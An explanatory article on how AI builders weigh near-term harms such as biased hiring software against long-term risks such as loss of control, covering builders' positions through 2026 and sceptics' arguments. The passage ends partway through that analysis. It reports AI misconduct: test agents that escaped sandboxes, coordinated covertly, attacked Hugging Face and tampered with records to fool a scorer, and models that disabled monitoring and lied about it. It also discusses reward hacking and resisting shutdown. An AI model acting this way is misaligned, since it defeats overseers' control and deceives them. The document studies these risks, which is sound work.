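# Why some AI builders dismiss safety concerns, and how near-term harms are weighed against long-term risks

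## What do people mean by near-term and long-term AI risk?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) usually use "near-term harms" for problems such as software wrongly rejecting a job applicant today, and "long-term risk" for dangers such as a future system that its own makers cannot switch off. The people who build AI disagree about how seriously to take each, partly because they use the same words for different things.

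Alleged discrimination by hiring software is a near-term risk that has already reached court. In 2023 Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday, an American company whose software helps employers handle job applications. He accuses its algorithm of discriminating against him by race, age and disability (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also claims that the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have since joined the age-related part of the suit. Workday disputes the allegations, and in a November 2026 filing it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A class-action hearing should follow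 in March 2027 (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

An AI system that no one can stop is still hypothetical. In one scenario, a company gives an AI system internet access, permission to run code and an account for renting computing power, then finds it working towards something the company never intended. By the time staff try to shut it down, copies of it are running on machines they do not control.

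### The basic terms

*Near-term harms* are damage that AI systems already do, or could do with the abilities they have now: discrimination, fraud, surveillance, job loss, unsafe products. Researchers have measured some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, cites one study in which writers' monthly earnings on an online labour platform had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. In another, clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after three months of working with AI support. The report found many documented cases of scams and fake sexual images, but little systematic data on how common they are.

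*Long-term risk* is the customary name for catastrophe from AI more capable than today's. The name has aged badly. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, could still place the most dangerous systems "in the longer term". By September 2026 the predictions that people were arguing over on American television concerned 2030, as Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports. So the phrase now tells a reader how capable the AI would have to be, and very little about when. (Some critics doubt that the line between near-term and long-term is a real one at all.)

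The AI in question is usually *superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a machine whose thinking is far better than people's in nearly every field that matters (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, 2025). In many accounts, AI reaches this level through *recursive self-improvement*, in which it does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so that progress speeds up. As early as 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines.

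*Existential risk* is a narrower term that covers human extinction and any permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. An AI accident that killed a million people would be a catastrophe without being existential. If people handed so many decisions to machines that they could never take them back, that would count as existential even if nobody died. The best-known warning is a single sentence from May 2023, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reproduces. Its signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...".

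*Misuse* is harm that people do with AI on purpose, such as a criminal gang using a model to find a way into a hospital's network. It is both a near-term and a long-term risk. Bengio and colleagues note that criminals and state-backed attackers already use general-purpose AI, and that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Yampolskiy thinks deliberate malice is the strongest argument against sceptics of AI risk, since a sceptic can dispute any particular accident but has no obvious way to prevent someone from building a dangerous system intentionally. This argument establishes that somebody may try, but not how much damage they could do.

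*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. One early chatbot threatened to blackmail a user, but this was not a loss of control because its makers could still change it or take it offline. According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control would require a system with abilities that could defeat oversight, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity, such as one with access to cloud computing. In laboratory tests, models had already disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about having done so. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed for an actual loss of control, though this judgment may not apply to later systems.

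### How a system comes to pursue the wrong thing

An AI system can act against its makers' wishes even if nobody built malice into it. In training by reward, developers let a system try many actions, score each result, and adjust the system's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score only stands in for what the developers want, so a system can score well without doing what they want. Brookings describes a boat-racing game in which developers rewarded an agent for points, assuming that points meant winning. The agent learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A better score would have fixed that, but Bengio and colleagues describe a different failure that can occur even when the score is right. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored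 it and went to the old spot. During training, getting the coin and going to that spot had required the same behaviour, so nobody could tell which goal the agent had learned until the coin was moved. Using human judges does not remove the problem either. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

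Bostrom applies this worry to superintelligence in his paper-clip story. Someone gives a superintelligent system the sole goal of making paper clips. The system takes resources from everything else because more resources mean more paper clips. It also resists when its owners try to switch it off, because it can't make paper clips once it is off. The same reasoning would apply to almost any other goal. The general argument, called *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Builders disagree about whether real AI systems would behave like this.

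### Builders and commentators

AI builders, meaning everyone who makes AI or its essential parts, include several kinds of company. *Frontier laboratories* such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable general models. *Chip makers* supply the processors. The most important is Nvidia, led by chief executive Jensen Huang, and demand for AI has made it the most valuable company in the world. *Platform companies* such as Meta and Microsoft put AI into their services, which have enormous numbers of users.

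Developers of *open-weight models*, such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, publish a model's trained parameters (its "weights") so that anyone can download and run it. This gives researchers and small firms a tool they could not have afforded to build. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

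Academic pioneers are another group. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's models. Many people and firms belong to more than one group. LeCun was also Meta's chief AI scientist for years, and Google owns a frontier laboratory, runs platforms and designs its own chips.

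Workday, which sells hiring software, does not fit clearly into any of these groups. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday told the court that two different companies built the features the applicants complain about, and that each employer decides which to switch on. When several companies are involved in this way, it can be hard to say who is responsible for a near-term harm, whereas warnings of catastrophe tend to concern a few well-known laboratories.

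*AI ethics scholars* study what existing systems do to people, especially people with little power to object. Timnit Gebru, a former Google research scientist, is one of the most prominent. *Safety researchers*, such as Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, behave as their makers intend. Philosophers have supplied much of the vocabulary and raised some of the doubts. Shannon Vallor argues that general intelligence requires sentience and that language models have no mechanism for it.

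Journalists disagree about how many sides the AI safety debate has. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a news agency piece, described "warring camps" with a cautious middle. Eleven days later, McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, rejected the idea of two opposing sides and described a range of factions, profiling figures from Gebru to the political strategist Steve Bannon. McQue's account is more useful because some critics don't fit on a spectrum between two camps. Gebru, for example, criticises the laboratories severely without sharing the fear of extinction.

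### Three labels

"Doomer" began as internet slang for someone gloomy about the world's prospects in general. In arguments about AI, critics apply it to people who think AI may well destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, and headline writers now use it too. "P(doom)" means a person's own estimate of the probability of such an outcome. Yampolskiy, who is on the worried side, uses the hostile label "AI risk denier", modeled on climate change denial. The comparison is loaded, as he partly concedes. Because nobody can yet test a superintelligence, he reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems and calls doubts about the risks of future ones "skepticism".

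An "accelerationist" wants AI to develop faster and with fewer restrictions. Followers of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", proudly call themselves accelerationists, and many of them treat the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" as a statement of their beliefs. They call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. Critics use "accelerationist" more broadly, for almost anyone who opposes regulating AI. An older school of philosophy, also called accelerationism, was about intensifying capitalism.

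Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some members made preventing AI catastrophe a priority early on. Members use the name themselves, but opponents now also apply it to AI safety advocates in general, including those with no connection to the movement. For example, Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that in September 2026 an account on X with links to the US Department of War announced that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who criticize the movement for different reasons, group it with six other currents of thought under the acronym TESCREAL. One of the six is longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies let people invoke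 extinction to justify costly or harmful projects.

### What "dismissing" a danger can mean

A person who dismisses a danger may believe that it isn't real, or that it is real but doesn't deserve priority now. Someone may also agree that the danger is real and deserves priority now, but reject the proposed remedy, such as a new law or a pause in development.

Different evidence bears on each of these positions. A test in which a model evades shutdown is evidence against the view that loss of control is impossible, but it has little bearing on whether a licensing law would work. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Yampolskiy quotes, once sorted the objections he heard from technical audiences in a similar way, into denial, deflection and the oversimplified instant solution. Denial and deflection closely match the first two positions. The instant solution differs from the third,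 because Russell meant people who accept the problem and then offer too easy a fix, while people in the third group reject someone else's fix. Rejecting a fix need not be a mistake, and someone who is very worried about AI catastrophe can still think a particular bill useless.

Public statements seldom keep to one of these meanings. In September 2026, while the heads of some laboratories were warning of catastrophe, Huang told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. His claim covers only one year, though it sounds like a flat denial of the danger. In the same interview, as Hong reports, he called concerns about AI safety legitimate but objected to one remedy, wanting companies held to existing laws before anyone wrote new ones. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that days later he called existential fears a "distraction",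 which is a judgment about priorities, and also "not grounded on science". He added that if laboratories insist they cannot control their products, "we have to shut the labs down", which would be a far harsher remedy than the rules he opposed.

A July 2025 Brookings commentary is a clearer case of denying priority. It describes existential risk as a problem that developers must eventually face but "not today's most urgent AI research priority". This ranking still depends partly on a view of the danger itself, namely that superintelligence is remote and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so anyone who held the ranking for that reason would need to reconsider it.

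President Trump's refusal to regulate is an example of the remaining combination. "I'm not going to stifle growth", he wrote, citing the race with China. Hong notes that he had also said existing criminal and civil law could handle concerns about AI. This could mean that the danger is small, or that it is serious but the country already has the tools to deal with it.

People respond to near-term harms with the same mix of arguments. In the filings described in Bot Mutiny, Workday denies the harm by arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored the applicants in the age group. It also rejects the remedy, arguing that they should not be able to sue together. People who fear extinction could accept that biased hiring software is real and still rank it low. But when the Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement, it called it "crucial" to address the damage AI was already doing and also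 asked for action on future systems.

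## Which AI builders dismiss the danger, and which warn of it?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI development should slow down, while the head of the chip maker Nvidia called predictions of catastrophe irresponsible. The argument is older than all three companies, and several people in it have changed their minds at least once.

### Before 2026

The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In 1960 the journal *Science* published a warning and, four months later, a builder's rebuttal. The warning came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener thought that machines able to learn could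 outgrow their designers' limits. Because they also work much faster than people, their owners might notice a mistake only after the machine had finished making it. Wiener wrote that people had therefore better be sure that the purpose they give such a machine is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, replied to Wiener under the same title, with "A Refutation" added. Samuel had written a program that learned to play checkers better than he did, but he saw no threat from learning machines. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people did not put in. The two men were partly talking past each other, since a badly chosen purpose is also something people put in.

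In 2009 the profession's view was closer to Samuel's. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, had asked a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future. Most of them doubted that machines would improve themselves explosively or that people would lose control of them on a large scale, but the panel recommended more research on checking how complex systems behave.

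The entrepreneur Elon Musk was far less calm. "We are summoning the demon," he said in 2014, as quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. The best-known reply came a year later from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who compared worrying about evil killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng allowed that such machines might exist in the distant future, but he thought it was too early to work on the problem, just as nobody needs to work on crowding on Mars before anyone has settled there. This objection gets weaker as AI gets better, whereas Samuel's would apply to a machine of any ability.

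In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. Musk and Bengio signed it, as Gizmodo reports. The one-sentence extinction statement that followed in May did not ask for a pause, which probably made it easier for people building the models to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, along with Hinton and Bengio. Horvitz also signed, fourteen years after his sceptical panel, but LeCun, then at Meta, did not.

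By 2025 governments and companies were talking mostly about opportunity. At a summit in Paris that February, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. In May Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate two years earlier, told a Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing models.

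### The summer of 2026

By the middle of July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). All three wanted outsiders to test these models before the public could use them, and all three wanted the United States to lead. They differed over who should have the last word:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day.
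- Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. It would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become compulsory.
- Altman proposed an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies.

Hassabis's plan drew public praise from Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, and from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

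That month OpenAI also disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Semafor, Altman said on a podcast that this was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally" and that OpenAI had stopped training the model. On 29 July he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

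A day earlier, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists some of the senior signatories: Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, in case AI systems begin designing their successors faster than anyone can understand or control. It does not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted only the ability to pause.

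Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the other side in the same week. He set out his position at length on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, where he found it surprising that talk among AI developers was "so filled with doom". He did not understand why anyone who believed that AI would make most people irrelevant would rush to build it. (About four weeks later, as it happened, an employee of one of those companies would give an answer.)

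Zuckerberg does acknowledge the danger, however. He lists keeping human control over superintelligence among the concerns Meta is working on, and he accepts that a self-improving system could, in theory, come to command more intelligence than everyone else combined. But he rejects the usual remedy because he thinks no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, since people want incompatible things. He thinks safety has to come from a balance of power in which billions of people have AI agents that check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He therefore concludes that the most dangerous course would be for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also warns that the United States could lose its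 lead if American releases were delayed by even a month.

Huang had been blunter in July, when he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" and warned policymakers against being guided by "science fiction", according to Hong (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*.

### September: a resignation and the replies

In a blog post called "An Alien Mind", published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed "for much longer". His colleague Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power beyond anyone's control, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

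Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the X post announcing his departure, in which he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

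Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to behave less responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that such resignations are fairly common in the industry but that Anthropic had largely avoided them. That Tuesday, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

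Public agreement from current employees was more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He also said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors, an answer Zuckerberg had said he couldn't imagine.

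These estimates cover different periods. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's 10% runs to 2036. Huang's later "0% chance" referred to 2030, so it conflicts far more directly with Coxon's estimate than with Hubinger's.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. More senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, as Fortune (2026) points out, but the size of the audience was new. Axios reported that nobody was calling AI an imminent threat and that the warnings were about what would follow once AI could improve itself. By 10 September that was hard to maintain, because Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had written an influential 2016 safety paper with Amodei, was describing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic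 researcher’s human extinction warning*).

#### Amodei's essay

Amodei published his own response, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He writes that two developments convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly.

One was recursive self-improvement. Since roughly that summer, Amodei says, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The other was the Hugging Face incident. It did little harm, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet, by which he means control a huge network of hijacked computers.

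His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, as bank supervisors sometimes do, with much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments and would examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because the law makes some kinds of coordination difficult. The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as their compliance can be verified. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, but an agreed limit on the rate of progress would still depend on other companies.

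Amodei also explains why he saw little point in pausing in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them for alignment problems was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show the faults that researchers need to study, so he thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

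CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him. Altman wrote that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. He said development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but that pacing did not mean stopping.

#### Trump, Huang and LeCun

Within days, Chinese authorities, President Trump and Huang dismissed the warnings as fearmongering, according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). Martindale also found that supporters of open-weight models were much less keen on a slowdown than the large Western laboratories. Beijing had its own reason to object, because Amodei had called for curbs on Chinese AI development.

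Trump refused new regulation, and in a September post on his social network he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". On 19 September he announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and an AI "czar", though Hong notes that Trump named nobody and gave no timetable.

His administration's conduct had been less consistent than his posts. That summer Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. Some officials privately admitted to Axios that a completely hands-off approach could not last.

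In the CBS interview on 20 September where he gave the "0% chance", Huang also called the predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible" and suspected "ulterior reasons" behind them. Earlier that month, at a G20 event, he had argued that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" but not theoretical harm, and compared AI to cars, which became safer as they improved. But he does take misbehaving AI agents seriously as an engineering problem. On 28 September Nvidia released a safety platform with two main parts. One confines agents to isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks, and the other monitors them from separate hardware and can cut off an agent that tries to escape. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach. Hong observes that fast AI development sells more Nvidia chips, and that demand for protection against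 rogue agents would too.

LeCun's dismissal goes further. In an interview with Fortune published on 1 October, he said that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), his much-quoted "zero concerns" referred to the recent incidents with rogue agents, which he blamed on badly designed test environments and called "totally preventable". He considered Amodei deluded. LeCun has left Meta and now has a company in Paris, AMI Labs, which builds "world models", AI that learns to predict how its surroundings will change.

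### November: limits on speed and limits on ability

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown that these were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought they could fix this, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. In August, Zuckerberg had called keeping models internal the most dangerous course. Anthropic partly agreed with him on this point, replying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

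Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published that month, outlines a possible law for the most powerful models. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps for the whole industry, even though the president had called the danger a hoax.

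He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He also thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that they can make it very small with the right choices. He therefore objects to treating it as a fixed probability, like a roll of dice.

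The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would agree on the ceiling and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Unlike Amodei's speed limits, which would govern how fast AI improves, the ceiling would apply however slowly a company reached it. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

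### Who holds which position

The table gives the positions of eight builders as of December 2026. Its last column distinguishes denying a danger, denying that it deserves priority, and rejecting a remedy.

| Builder | Business | On extinction or loss of control | What they dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Frontier laboratory | A serious risk that careful choices could make very small; wants slower progress | One remedy: a halt or pause |
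| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Frontier laboratory | Signed the 2023 statement; wants slower progress and agreed limits on ability | One remedy: stopping development |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Frontier laboratory owned by a platform company | Signed the 2023 statement; proposed a standards body in July 2026 | No dismissal on record |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Frontier laboratory | Has warned since 2014; agreed with Amodei in September 2026 | No dismissal on record |
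| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Platform company | Praised Hassabis's plan in July 2026 | No dismissal on record |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Platform company that also trains its own models | A real concern, best met by giving everyone superintelligence | The remedies: slower releases and restricted access |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Chip maker | "Complete nonsense"; a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 | The danger, its priority, and new AI laws |
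| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Start-up building world models | Does not worry "at all" | The danger |

Only Huang and LeCun deny the danger itself, and neither runs a company that trains the largest language models. For Nadella, the table lists only praise for a regulatory plan, which is weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is. The table includes no Chinese developers. The closest thing to a statement from one of them came in November 2025, when Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said publicly that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, though he was talking mainly about jobs.

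A chief executive's view is also a poor guide to what the company's researchers think. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* points out that Zhao and Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, both signed "Pacing the Frontier" while Zuckerberg was arguing against slowing down.

### Changes of mind

Altman has changed his position the most. In 2015 he called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He signed the extinction statement in 2023. By 2025 he was resisting mandatory approval of new models, although that same year he compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. At the start of August 2026 he was "trying to occupy both sides of the divide", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), and by the end of November he was proposing a limit on AI capabilities. His view of the danger seems to have changed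 less than his view of what governments should do about it.

Hinton changed his mind about the danger. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it, and said he had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 years away.

Zuckerberg has moved in the opposite direction, at least on open-weight models. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might publish less. A year later Zuckerberg announced that Meta would soon resume releasing some open models, and he called restricting them a mistake. But he accepted one new check on himself by giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for each release.

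Amodei has always considered the risk serious, but he has changed his mind about the remedy. In 2023 he thought that slowing down would achieve little, and by September 2026 he considered it necessary. He has also said that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely.

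## Do the sceptical builders' technical arguments hold up?

Builders who dismiss the danger of AI give five main technical reasons. They say present systems are too limited to be dangerous, machines have no drives, safety is ordinary engineering, gradual progress will leave time to intervene, and the alarming incidents so far came from human carelessness. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested all five in some way, and both sides have cited it since.

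### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a piece of software with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

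The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

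Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them worked out how to leave messages for other agents through an internal service that the sandboxes shared. More than 50 agents were using this message board within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They soon discovered how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they started several large projects to fool the scorer. (What an agent "believed" here means what it wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem.)

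One of these projects turned into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They got deep into the company's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can replace the footage. But OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have received full scores on the first day.

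Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected the group's research to be useful to them and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% joined. When agents tampered with records, the reasoning the investigators saw was always about tricking the automated scorer, never about deceiving people.

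These conclusions rest on six days' work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The model they used for this, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught a number of its errors and expect they missed others.

### "Present systems are too limited"

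LeCun gave the latest version of this argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, as 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported for a Korean news site. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. To take control from people, an AI would have to understand the real world well enough to predict what its actions will cause.
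2. Outside mathematics and software development, present systems only reproduce knowledge that people have already built up, and they do not understand the real world well enough.
3. Therefore present systems cannot take control from people.

The second premise's exception for software matters a great deal, because an AI would use software skills to break into computers, copy itself or help build its successor, and these are the abilities that worry people most. The July agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems, so they were certainly not reproducing existing knowledge.

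But the agents also provide some evidence for LeCun's low opinion of what AI understands. Hundreds of them worked for days to get round a check that did not exist, because they had read a research paper about the test and assumed that OpenAI was following it. This bad misjudgment made them more dangerous, since an agent that understood its situation better would have submitted its flag and left Hugging Face alone.

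The first premise is also doubtful. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish catastrophes caused by an AI pursuing its own goals from those caused by accident or misuse, which require much less intelligence. They cite a 2022 experiment with a system that was designed to find medicines and had no general understanding of the world. Researchers easily repurposed it to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known.

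Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at the French research institute Inria, attacks the idea of superintelligence more directly. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he describes Hinton's argument that people will reproduce the workings of the brain in silicon, copy the result as often as they like, and combine what the copies learn, so that its abilities grow exponentially. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. The July incident lends a little support to the step about combining what copies learn. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and Wijk and colleagues think that together they did things that one such agent could not have done alone, however long it ran. But the copies were only sharing notes and tools, which is far from exponential growth.

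So the events of 2026 show that low estimates of what AI can do, at least with computers, were wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* had judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but by August 2026 OpenAI was writing that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The events of July do not show whether more capable systems will be uncontrollable. For days nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, but once people noticed, they stopped the agents.

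LeCun's conclusion also covers only present systems, while most of the warnings are about later ones. He thinks AI needs a kind of world model that current systems lack and that his own company is trying to build. If he is right, his argument will no longer be reassuring once somebody builds one.

### "Machines have no drives"

Samuel's objection of 1960, that a machine has no will, is still in use. Jordan told Cerf that "doomers" had turned the July incident into a story about self-aware agents looking for a way to destroy humanity, which he called science fiction. Spelled out, the objection looks like this:

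1. People and animals seek power and try to stay alive because evolution gave them drives to do so.
2. Machines did not evolve, and nobody has given them such drives.
3. Therefore machines will not seek power or resist being switched off.

The usual reply is that the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. This is the argument from instrumental convergence. Suppose, for example, that a company puts an AI agent in charge of cutting its delivery costs.

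1. The agent compares the actions open to it by how far each would cut costs, and chooses the best.
2. Some things would help it whatever the details of the job, such as more computing power, more information and access to more of the company's systems. They would help just as much if the goal were to cure a disease.
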